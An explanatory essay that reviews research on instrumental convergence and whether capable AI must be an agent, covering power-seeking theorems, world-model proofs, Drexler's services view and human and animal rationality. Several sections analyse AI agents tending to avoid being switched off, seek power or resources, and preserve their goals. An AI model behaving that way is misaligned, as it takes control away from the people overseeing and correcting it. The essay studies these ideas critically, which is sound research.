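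Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a formal model in which the universe is divided into separate regions and the agent doesn't care what happens in one of them. A "cheap lunch" in that region is a plan that may need resources at first but eventually returns at least as much as it used, such as building solar panels that generate as much energy as it took to make them. If the agent has enough spare resources to carry out this plan, doing so never leaves it worse off, and leaves it better off if the extra resources make a better plan possible somewhere else. They conclude that an agent's indifference to a region doesn't protect whoever lives there.

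The proof is sound, but in the model a plan's value depends only on the final state of the universe, so the model is poorly suited to an agent that cares how soon it gets results. The model also assumes that the agent is completely indifferent to what happens in the region. An agent with even a slight preference for leaving the region alone might do so if the resources there were worth little to it.

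Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that reasoning like Bostrom's faces a more basic difficulty, because it needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. Buying a lottery ticket makes owning a yacht very slightly more likely, but it isn't obvious that everyone who wants a yacht has a reason to buy a ticket.

### A fork in the road

A small model shows why keeping options open might suit most goals. A traveller comes to a fork where road A leads to one village and road B leads to a crossroads with roads to three others. Suppose we know nothing about the traveller's preferences, so we draw the values of the four villages independently from the same distribution. Each village is then equally likely to be the traveller's favourite, so the favourite lies along road B with probability 3/4. With nine villages beyond the crossroads, the probability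 would be 9/10.

This works only if the traveller can choose at the crossroads. If a coach took each passenger to one of the three villages at random, the traveller would have to compare A's village with the average of the other three. With a symmetrical distribution, such as a bell curve, each road would be the better choice half the time.

A toll on road B also weakens the tendency. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The village on road A is worth 0.5 on average, and the best of the three on road B is worth 0.75 on average. If the toll is c, the traveller takes road B with probability 1 − c − (1 − c⁴)/4.

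| Toll on road B | Probability of taking road B |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |

So a toll of a quarter of the full range is enough to cancel the advantage of having three villages to choose from.

The figure of 3/4 also depends on our not knowing which villages travellers tend to prefer. Suppose we learn that A's village has the only market for miles around and is the favourite of 60% of travellers. Road B then leads to a traveller's favourite with probability 40%, although it still offers three times as many villages. Building more villages beyond the crossroads would not change that probability unless some of the travellers who favour A's village preferred the new ones.

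The answer depends on what we count, as does the share of possible minds that are rational. Suppose travellers care only about inns. If A's village has three inns and each of the others has one, each road leads to three possible destinations, so the probability is 1/2.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves results of this kind for a large class of situations called Markov decision processes. Each has a finite set of states, and the agent's actions move it between them, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is there. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much discounted reward as possible.

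Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent gets whatever it does. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as later rewards count for more. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state has a power of 2/3 if the agent can either stay there for good or move to one other state and stay there. The crossroads, with its three villages, has a power of 3/4 if the traveller settles in one of them.

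The main proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose the agent can go left or right, and the right side contains a copy of everything it could do on the left. If a reward function makes going left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes going right better. Every reward function that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right, so those favouring the left can never be a majority. If the right also offers something extra that would be best under some reward function, then in at least some cases a majority favour the right.

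Turner and colleagues prove that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being switched off, provided that the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. "Most" here means most of the different results we get by taking any assignment of rewards to states and shuffling the rewards in every possible way. Being off is a single state that the agent can't leave, and there are usually many other states where it could end up. In the video game Pac-Man, a player about to meet a ghost can die at once or turn away and keep thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions favour turning away, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

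The same argument applies to states other than death. A robot that cares about its average reward will tend not to stay forever in any one particular spot in a room. Being switched off differs only in that the robot can't move on afterwards.

The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments where the agent can see the current state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that agents in most real tasks can see only part of their situation. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour under most reward functions. "Most" here means only that one side gets at least as many votes as the other, so the theorems don't establish how large the majority is.

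The most serious limitation for prediction is that counting every shuffle once treats them all as equally likely, whereas designers choose rewards for a reason. Turner and colleagues accept this but suspect that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the argument from instrumental convergence that AI systems will seek power and be hard to align with human aims.

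### What randomly chosen desires favour

Gallow tests the thesis in a different way, using an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. Her desires can be about anything, including her own actions, and we know nothing about them. Gallow represents this ignorance with three assumptions. How much we expect Sia to value an outcome is the same for every outcome. She is as likely to value an outcome more than we expect by any given amount as she is to value it less by that amount. Knowing how much she values one outcome doesn't help us predict how much she values another. It follows that in any single choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one would make her rich and the other would destroy her.

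Critics object that considering a single choice misses the point of the thesis, which is about getting into a better position for later choices. Gallow also considers choices among more than two options and sequences of choices, and finds three biases.

One bias is towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can have either of two outcomes for certain, or toss a coin between two others. If the values of all four outcomes come from the same bell curve, she will choose the coin about 30% of the time and each certain outcome about 35% of the time. The value of the coin toss is an average of two outcomes, and averages are less often extreme, so the toss is less likely to be either the best or the worst of the three options.

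Sia also tends to favour choices that lead to more choices. Gallow imagines a game in which, each day, she can either take that day's prize and end the game or wait for a different prize the next day. She will probably wait on the first day, because she would stop only if she preferred that day's prize to every later one.

The third bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose Sia will soon choose between two prizes, and a change in her desires would make her choose the first. If her desires change, she will get the first prize with new desires, but if she keeps them, she could get either prize with her old desires. If she values these three outcomes independently, with values drawn from the same distribution, she will keep her desires with probability 2/3.

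Gallow doesn't find a general bias towards survival, resources or technology. A preference for more choices can even favour risking death. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying and then, if she survives, face the same choice again. With random desires, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing leads to more choices. This result depends on the safe option ending the game. In ordinary life, staying safe usually leaves more choices open than dying does, so the same bias would often favour survival. But the predictor would have to examine the particular situation to find out whether it does.

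These are also only tendencies. Gallow notes that people picking a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are very unlikely to choose either.

### Where power can't be ranked

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the thesis. He objects that earlier theorems rely on specific assumptions about an agent's environment or its goals, such as that it wants to maximise its total reward over time. He assumes only that the agent maximises expected utility, that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes, and that we have no reason to expect it to value one outcome more than another.

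For Tarsney, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. If position X offers every lottery that position Y does and some others as well, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose X than Y. If X extends the range in every direction, the agent can always do a little better at X by moving some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It will then almost certainly choose X, and will accept a small enough risk to get there.

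Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that stays alive can usually still choose to do nothing. So does free information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. These results make the idea of convergence precise without assuming particular goals. But Tarsney concedes that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others. For example, someone who works every weekend for a promotion gains money and influence but gives up free time.

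Tarsney proves that no score for power can always predict which of two positions an agent with random goals is more likely to choose, if the score must rank any two positions, even when neither includes the other. We can adapt his proof to a college that allocates ten rooms by drawing tickets from a hat. Each room has one ticket, and a student may either remove one room's ticket or add two extra tickets for one room.

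| Student | Chance of a good room after removing a ticket | Chance of a good room after adding two tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Likes every room except one | 100% | 92% |
| Likes only one room | 11% | 25% |

The easygoing student should remove the ticket for the one bad room, and the fussy student should add tickets for the one good room. We can't say which choice will be more popular unless we know how fussy students tend to be, and calling one choice "more powerful" wouldn't help us predict it.

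The difficulty nearly disappears for an agent that could gain almost absolute power, because both kinds of student would want to be able to bring about any outcome they liked. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to be more useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent with a good chance of such power, unless the attempt would require large sacrifices or the agent already expects to get most of what it wants. In a world with many powerful rivals, the thesis may be much less useful for prediction.

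An agent can also seek power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends who all want mushrooms and green peppers on a pizza. Each would give way if anyone suggested something else, so each has complete power over the toppings. Conflict becomes more likely when agents want different things and won't give way.

The assumption that agents maximise expected utility is strong, and Tarsney himself doubts the arguments that capable agents must do so. But the informal thesis doesn't depend on that assumption. For example, a sailor who can't compare two islands can still see that a boat would be useful for reaching either.

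### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Gallow considers keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require even this. They describe Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up this goal on Monday night, when there is no cake to refuse, and declines a slice from a friend on Tuesday. They conclude that Ronya was never instrumentally irrational, because she never failed at a goal she still had.

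In an online discussion of the article, a critic gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that unless she presses a button, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish the wall. The critic argues that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational on the first day, because she still wants a blue wall and needs to press the button to get one. The article answers this kind of objection by arguing that it isn't irrational to arrange to fail at a goal one will no longer have when the failure happens.

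The critic seems right about Marian if she wants the wall to be blue. Her desire is about the wall, and it won't be satisfied just because she stops caring. The answer works better for an agent that judges each day by whatever goal it has that day. Another participant points out that such an agent might even want to switch to a goal that is very easy to achieve. A capable agent could be of this second kind, so a predictor who knows only that a mind is capable can't be sure it will protect its goals.

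Southan and colleagues agree that keeping a goal usually makes it easier to achieve. They deny only that giving it up is irrational, and they make no prediction about what agents will do. People sometimes willingly accept changes to their goals. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to come to value that child in a way they don't yet.

### Can a flexible mind have one rigid goal?

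Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that an agent whose every decision serves one fixed goal could not be flexible enough to cope with a complicated world. He attributes this to what AI researchers call the frame problem, in which the number of possible sequences of events grows too quickly for any computer to examine them all. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, an agent would have to consider lightning, termites, nesting birds and much else. The solutions also interfere with one another. If the agent replaced wood with metal to keep out termites, it would have to guard against rust.

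Animals manage without examining everything because evolution has given them many separate preferences. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it. These preferences often conflict, which Heylighen considers an advantage because each keeps the others from going to extremes. He thinks language models have absorbed a similar mixture of values from human writing. If someone asked a model to plan a paperclip factory, it would choose steps that seemed plausible and would not suggest using people as raw material.

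The convergence thesis doesn't require an agent to find the best possible plan by considering everything, which Heylighen gives good reason to doubt any agent could do. A shopkeeper has good reason to keep some savings because he can't list every mishap that might close the shop. The harder the future is to foresee, the more useful it is to have resources that can serve many purposes. An agent can also pursue a fixed goal with rough shortcuts, as a chess program does when it ignores most of the possible moves, although Heylighen might reply that chess is a very narrow world.

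The thesis also doesn't require a single goal, since someone with twenty conflicting aims will find money useful for most of them. The conflict has more effect on how much money they pursue. A person who also wants evenings with their family will stop earning at some point, whereas the agent with 32 paperclips might never stop checking them. So if capable minds usually have many competing values, we should expect them to seek resources more moderately than Bostrom's examples suggest.

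### Predicting with and without the goal

Someone who knows an agent's goal can consider what that goal requires in the agent's situation. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could use more computers and has a good reason to keep running. The milk carrier needs a clear road. Knowing the goal can also overturn the general expectation that agents will try to survive, since an agent whose only goal is to end its own existence will not. Bostrom warns that even when we know an agent's goal, we may foresee what it will try to obtain but not how, just as we might expect Kasparov to win a chess game without foreseeing his moves.

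If we don't know the goal of an agent that plans ahead, the safest prediction is that it will keep something useful for many purposes when doing so has almost no downside. For example, we could reasonably expect an alien spacecraft not to dump its spare fuel for no reason, but we would have much less reason to expect it to make a dangerous detour to collect more. The prediction is weakest when the agent has to give up one kind of opportunity to gain another, as the students do with their tickets.

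Partial knowledge about a mind can help a great deal in predicting what it will do. Bostrom says it would not be surprising if an evolved intelligent alien cared about food, injury, predators or its offspring. Someone who knew that the spacecraft's crew had evolved could base predictions on these likely motives instead of treating every goal as equally probable, just as we changed our prediction about the travellers once we knew about the market.

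All of these predictions assume that the mind has goals. Gallow grants this for the sake of argument, but asks why a superintelligent system couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything.

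## Can a system be highly capable without being an agent?

A system that directs air traffic has to keep planes apart in snow, fog and emergencies, so it presumably needs some information about planes, whether or not it wants anything. Conant and Ashby (1970) used airports as an example in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, where they tried to prove that good control always requires a model. Many readers take their result, the good regulator theorem, to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, later work has cited the paper more than 1,700 times, although people still dispute whether it proves what its title claims.

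### What the good regulator theorem proves

A regulator is anything that responds to events in order to control an outcome. For an air traffic control tower, the events include the planes' positions and remaining fuel, and the responses are instructions to pilots. Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure this variation by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcome becomes harder to predict. Entropy doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good, so a tower that made every plane crash would also count as successful.

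The proof starts with a regulator that, in the same situation, sometimes brings about one outcome and sometimes another. This regulator could make outcomes more predictable by always choosing whichever of the two is more common overall, so it isn't the best possible one. The best regulator might still vary between responses that lead to the same outcome, but this variation achieves nothing. The simplest of the best regulators therefore gives one fixed response to each situation. Conant and Ashby call it a "model" of the system because the system's state fully determines the regulator's response.

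This is a very weak sense of "model". A shopkeeper who locks the door every night does the same thing whether or not burglars are about, and finds the stock still there every morning. By this definition, the habit of locking up is a model of the local burglars. Conant and Ashby also concede that a more complicated regulator could do just as well without being a model.

Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the proof assumes the regulator observes the system's state directly, whereas real regulators often have to infer it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) also considers the theorem's premises very unlikely to hold in practice. Still, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) fully accepts the strong reading, that the theorem shows regulation needs an internal model, although it denies that the theorem has anything to do with consciousness.

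Wentworth describes conditions under which a regulator would need a model. For example, a night nurse might leave a note about a patient for the day nurse before either knows what decisions the day will bring. If almost any question might come up, the note has to include everything the night's observations revealed about the patient's condition, and if space is short, it has to leave out everything else. Wentworth proves that the shortest note that still allows the best decisions must contain the equivalent of a correct probability for each condition the patient might have.

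*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. But the beliefs may be trivial. For example, we could credit a doorstop with a belief that never changes, like the one Dennett imagined for his lectern.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

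More recent theorems use a stronger idea of a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply the term "world model" to many things, including systems that generate video. Here it means an internal representation from which a system can predict the results of its actions.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider a doctor who judges how much danger patients are in. The doctor moves to a ward where every patient has taken a drug that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor knows about the drug but cannot practise there first. Richens and Everitt measure the doctor's performance by regret, which is how far the doctor's decisions fall short of the best possible ones.

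Suppose the doctor's regret stays low after every change of this kind. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments, an observer could then work out from the doctor's decisions alone how the relevant drugs, diseases and symptoms affect one another. This observer would mix different changes in various proportions and note the mixture at which the doctor's decision switches. The recovered causal model is exact if the decisions are perfect, and its errors are roughly proportional to the regret when the regret is small.

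The theorem covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the environment, such as classifying and predicting. A program that assessed patients accurately in every new ward would therefore need a causal model, even if it never treated anyone. So a causal model alone doesn't show that a capable system is an agent. The theorem also assumes that the doctor copes with changes to every relevant part of the environment. Richens and Everitt expect systems that cope with fewer changes to have less complete causal knowledge.

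*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that act over many steps in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then a second, or achieving either of two alternatives. The goal's depth, n, is the largest number of steps in any sequence that would satisfy it.

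The agent need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy a regret bound:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues don't require the agent to have rational preferences, so their argument doesn't depend on the coherence argument.

A small example shows how to recover a world model from such an agent. Suppose a lever releases a ball 30% of the time, but we don't know this figure. We give a robot a choice of two goals. It can press a blue button and then get at most r balls from ten pulls, or press a red button and then get more than r. We repeat this for different values of r.

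| r | Chance of at most r balls | Chance of more than r balls | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Blue |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Blue |

A perfect robot switches from red to blue when r reaches 3. From this alone, we can infer that the lever works between about 26% and 36% of the time. If the robot had to succeed only half as often as the best possible agent, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and we would learn less. We can do the same for every action in every state.

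With more pulls, the estimate improves. If P is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 when n is 101 and about 0.007 when n is 10,001. Even an agent that succeeded only a tenth as often as the best agent would reveal the probability to within about 0.02 when n is 10,001. But an imperfect agent may know little about very rare events, because an error of this size can be larger than the event's probability.

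Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not satisfy the regret bound. The method still recovered the probabilities with low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose partly at random. For random agents, δ has to be below one half, because if the robot tossed a coin to choose a button, it would succeed half the time at every value of r. That is always at least half as often as the best choice, but we could learn nothing about the lever from the robot's choices.

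Agents that are competent only at immediate goals are exempt. Suppose an agent has two levers and only wants a ball on the next pull. It needs to know which lever is better, but it makes the same choice whether they work 90% and 80% of the time or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect success at such goals puts no limits on what the individual probabilities might be. A program that labels X-rays might be exempt because its job is over once it has produced a label, though it could still need causal knowledge to remain accurate in a new hospital.

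These theorems don't show that a capable system has goals of its own. Someone else gives the robot each goal, and the proof assumes that the robot is good at pursuing whatever goal it gets. The conclusion is only that the robot knows its environment. Richens and colleagues add that their proof shows that the agent's choices contain a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

### Capable systems without goals

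The best-known argument that a system can be highly capable without being an agent comes from the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objects that researchers had usually imagined advanced AI as a rational agent, an idea that began as an idealised picture of human decision-makers. He proposes looking instead at how people develop AI systems and what tasks those systems perform. On this view, advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a limited job, such as designing circuits or checking the designs for faults.

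Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of the report imagines a far better version of Google Translate. It might handle hundreds of languages and complicated puns better than any human translator, but it would still be a translation app. It wouldn't want to take over the world, or even to become better at translating.

A translator can do only one kind of task, so it isn't capable in the broad sense. Drexler argues, in a talk recorded in EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), that a comprehensive set of services would together do the work that other people expect from a single general AI. If one of the services develops new ones, the group can also take on unfamiliar tasks. It may be misleading to call such a collection a mind, just as it would be to call all the businesses in a city a mind.

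Drexler points out in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) that every intelligence people knew before AI came from biological evolution. He thinks this has shaped our intuitions about what intelligence is. People and animals that never sought food or avoided danger left few descendants, so we have had little chance to see intelligence without wants.

A second proposal is for a single system that understands a great deal but doesn't act. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described such a system, which they call a Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. If someone asked whether a new drug would work, the system would give a probability, but it wouldn't aim to make the drug succeed. They also suggest using it to check other AI systems.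 It would estimate the probability that an action would cause harm, and a safeguard would block the action if the probability was too high.

It may be hard to keep such a system from becoming part of an agent. As Richens and colleagues point out, an accurate world model is enough to find a good course of action for any well-defined goal. A user could ask the Scientist AI which of a thousand business plans would probably earn the most, carry out the best one, report what happened and ask again. The user and the system would together behave like an agent, and a short program could replace the user. The goal would still come from the user or the program, which matters to anyone predicting what will happen, because the same system could help one user found a company and another close one down.

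Language models may be a third possibility. The 2022 essay *Simulators*, published under the name Janus, argues that a model trained to continue text is better understood as a simulator of many characters than as a single agent. The same model can continue a letter from a ruthless banker and then one from a monk who has given everything away. Each character has goals, but we would learn little about the model's general behaviour by asking which goals are its own.

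Shanahan and two colleagues made a related point in 2023 using the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it, but a language model may not have picked one. If we regenerate its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies.

The simulator view fits best when a model has learned only to imitate text. Further training to play a particular assistant makes some characters much more likely than others. If the same character pursued the same goals in nearly every situation, the whole system would be an agent by Dennett's standard, however it produced the behaviour. Someone predicting the system's behaviour therefore needs to know how stable the character is, and can't learn that from a single conversation.

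### The advantages of acting

In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outperform systems that only give advice, partly because agents would be faster and cheaper. An adviser has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, so a trading program that needed approval for every trade would lose to one that didn't.

Branwen also argued that agents would be better at thinking and learning, because they can choose what to compute and which data to collect. Suppose a chemist knows that a compound breaks down somewhere in a range of 1,024 degrees, and wants to find the temperature to within one degree. She needs ten tests if she tests the midpoint of the remaining range each time, but typically more than a thousand if someone else picks the temperatures at random. A system can gain in a similar way by deciding which example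 to study next or which line of reasoning to continue.

The second part of the argument matters more for universality, because it also applies to minds without customers. But it supports only a limited kind of agency. A chess program chooses which moves to examine in depth, which makes it play much better but doesn't give it goals outside chess. A Scientist AI could likewise choose which theory to examine next without wanting anything to happen in the world. It would be more like an ordinary agent if it also chose and ran its own experiments, since it would then have a use for laboratories, money and time.

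Commercial demand favours broader agency. Tarsney thinks it is far from obvious that every sufficiently capable AI must be an agent, but that people will probably choose to build agents, because a system that can carry out complicated plans by itself can replace human labour. Some critics of Drexler add that a collection of AI services might meet all the needs of the productive economy without satisfying someone who wants a system they can tell to make them money.

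By late 2026, companies were selling their leading models as agents, and people were using them that way. Given an instruction, such a model can write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again, often for hours without help. Branwen's prediction has been much more accurate than the expectation that the most capable AI would remain a set of tools that answer a question and stop, which was wrong.

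The evidence against Drexler is weaker, because he never said people wouldn't build agents. In his 2018 talk, he described agents as useful products of a technology that is not itself an agent. Four years after his report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his general picture still fitted well, although language models had developed in ways he hadn't anticipated. The same model can spend a day repairing software for one customer and translate a single sentence for another. Tarsney notes that a language model becomes much more agentic when other software carries out its plans and returns the results. Developers now also train models directly on long tasks, so their agency doesn't come only from the surrounding software.

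The engineering claim, that the AI systems people actually build will be rational agents, has therefore held up well with respect to agency. But this is weaker evidence about what capability requires, because companies had strong reasons to build capable agents and little reason to find out how capable a system could become without acting.

### Do abilities come in one package?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that systems can be ranked from least to most capable. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and they argue that any way of combining them into one score would be arbitrary. If they are right, ranking systems by capability and seeing where agency appears can't settle whether high capability requires agency.

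For example, suppose one system scores 95 in mathematics and 20 in running a shop, while another scores 50 and 60. If the two count equally, the first system wins with an average of 57.5 to 55. If running a shop counts twice as much as mathematics, the second wins with about 57 to 45, and neither weighting is the correct one.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it is superhuman at some tasks but fails at others that people find easy, sometimes within the same field. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's argument that AI need not pass through a humanlike stage before surpassing people. One of their examples is an image classifier that usually labels photographs correctly but can mislabel one after a change too small for anyone to see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in experiments that classifiers were responding consistently to real patterns in the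 images that people can't detect. Like optical illusions in people, such mistakes don't prove a lack of intelligence.

A system could meet their definition without being an agent, because the goals it mentions could belong to whoever is using the system, as they do with a calculator. But the argument does undermine a habit of inference that works well with people. If a stranger can explain a company's finances well, we can safely assume that they can also book a train and remember an appointment, and that they want to be paid. With a strange intelligence, we would need separate evidence for each of these. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against inferring broad ability from a high score on an IQ test, or a lack of it from one bizarre mistake.

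Even so, some combinations of abilities are impossible. Richens and colleagues proved that a system can't be good at a wide range of long tasks in an environment while knowing almost nothing about what actions lead to there. A system that could use this knowledge to plan could also pursue many other goals in the same environment. If an unknown system could complete almost any hundred-step task we set it in a factory, we could infer that it knew the factory well, but not what it would do there if nobody gave it a task.

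## What do humans and other animals show?

High capability does not seem to require consistent preferences. Humans can solve a far wider range of problems than any other animal, yet economists have known since the 1950s of two simple questions that lead many people to violate an axiom of expected utility theory.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published two questions about gambles in 1953. The first is a choice between 100 million francs for certain (option A) and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing (option B). The second is a choice between an 11% chance of 100 million (option C) and a 10% chance of 500 million (option D). Many people choose A and then D. They don't want to risk a guaranteed fortune, but when they will probably get nothing anyway, the bigger prize seems worth a slightly smaller chance.

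To see the conflict, imagine that each person draws one of 100 numbered tickets, which determines their prize in millions of francs.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. The options in each pair therefore differ only on the first eleven tickets, where A is identical to C and B to D. The independence axiom requires people to ignore what two options have in common, so someone who chooses A should also choose C. In terms of utilities, preferring A to B requires 0.11u(100) to be greater than 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0), and preferring D to C requires 0.11u(100) to be smaller than that sum.

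Leonard Savage, who proved one of the theorems that Thornley checked, admitted that he had first favoured A and D but changed his second choice after working through a table like this one. But when the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave students written arguments for both sides, most kept their original choices.

How often people choose inconsistently depends heavily on the details of the experiment. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed 81 experiments and called the paradox fragile. In one experiment with 236 people and imaginary prizes in the millions, about 44% chose A and D, and 7% made the opposite mistake of choosing B and C. But in a laboratory experiment with small real payments, only 6 of 74 people were inconsistent in either direction. Blavatskyy and colleagues also found that the usual pattern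 tends to reverse when the gamble moves equal amounts of probability to the best and worst outcomes.

The evidence for a related effect may be stronger. People often prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance divided by four, so switching preferences also violates independence. Some economists asked people how much each gamble was worth to them and found no systematic evidence of the effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox*, argue that this method is biased. Using a stricter test based on paired choices, they find that the effect is very common in existing data.

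### Consistency across many choices

A less demanding test is whether a person's choices fit any stable ranking. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 problems each. In each problem, the person divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only the points in one account, chosen at random with equal odds, would be paid out. The relative price of points in the two accounts varied between problems.

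Suppose in one problem a blue point costs as much as two red points, and Anna could buy 100 red points with her whole budget. She takes 20 red and 40 blue. In another problem the prices are swapped, and she takes 40 red and 20 blue. Each time, she could have bought the other combination and had a fifth of her budget left. If she always prefers more points to fewer, no single ranking of the combinations can explain both choices. Choi and colleagues measured consistency by how far the budgets would have to shrink before all such conflicts disappeared. Anna would score 0.8, and a perfectly consistent person would score 1.

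The average score was 0.881, so the typical person was fairly but not perfectly consistent. Households had 15–19% more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher, even after the researchers allowed for income and education. Inconsistency may have cost households money, or some other ability may have made people both wealthier and more consistent.

But a high score doesn't guarantee good decisions. Someone who always put every point into the red account would score a perfect 1, even though blue points were often cheaper and equally likely to pay out. When Choi and colleagues adjusted the test to count such choices as mistakes, the average score fell to 0.733.

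People in many countries depart from expected utility in similar ways. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put the questions about gambles from a famous study, including some modelled on Allais's, to 4,098 people in 19 countries. In the combined data, they again found 12 of the 13 effects they tested for, though some were weaker than in the original study.

What people want from an exchange varies across societies. In 2001, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported results from 15 small-scale societies for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the offer or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half, perhaps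 because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. These players had different goals but weren't necessarily incoherent, since a person can consistently care about fairness or about staying out of debt.

### Rankings and circles in other animals

In one experiment, gray jays made choices that ran in a circle. They could take one raisin from 28 cm inside a tube, two raisins from 42 cm or three from 56 cm. Every bird preferred one raisin to two, and two to three, but none preferred one to three. Perhaps the birds thought that one extra raisin wasn't worth going a little deeper into the tube, but that two extra raisins were worth going much deeper.

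Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's classic study of circular preferences and more than 20 others, on humans and animals, and argue that unambiguous evidence for such preferences is lacking. An animal that barely cares which option it gets may choose differently from one day to the next, and chance can then produce a circle. Deciding each of three pairs by coin toss produces one a quarter of the time, as in Manheim's count. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the jays, because every bird showed the same pattern.

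Reports of consistency need the same caution. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, researchers measured how long each of 40 female fish spent in front of different males. The preferences of 36 females formed a consistent ranking of three males, but random choices would have produced such a ranking for about 30 of the 40.

A consistent ranking is stronger evidence of rationality when it covers more options. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, gave male flies pairs of females from different inbred lines. The males' choices ranked ten lines in a single consistent order. If a coin toss had decided each pair, this would happen only about once in ten million attempts. Choosing by this order also helped the males produce more offspring.

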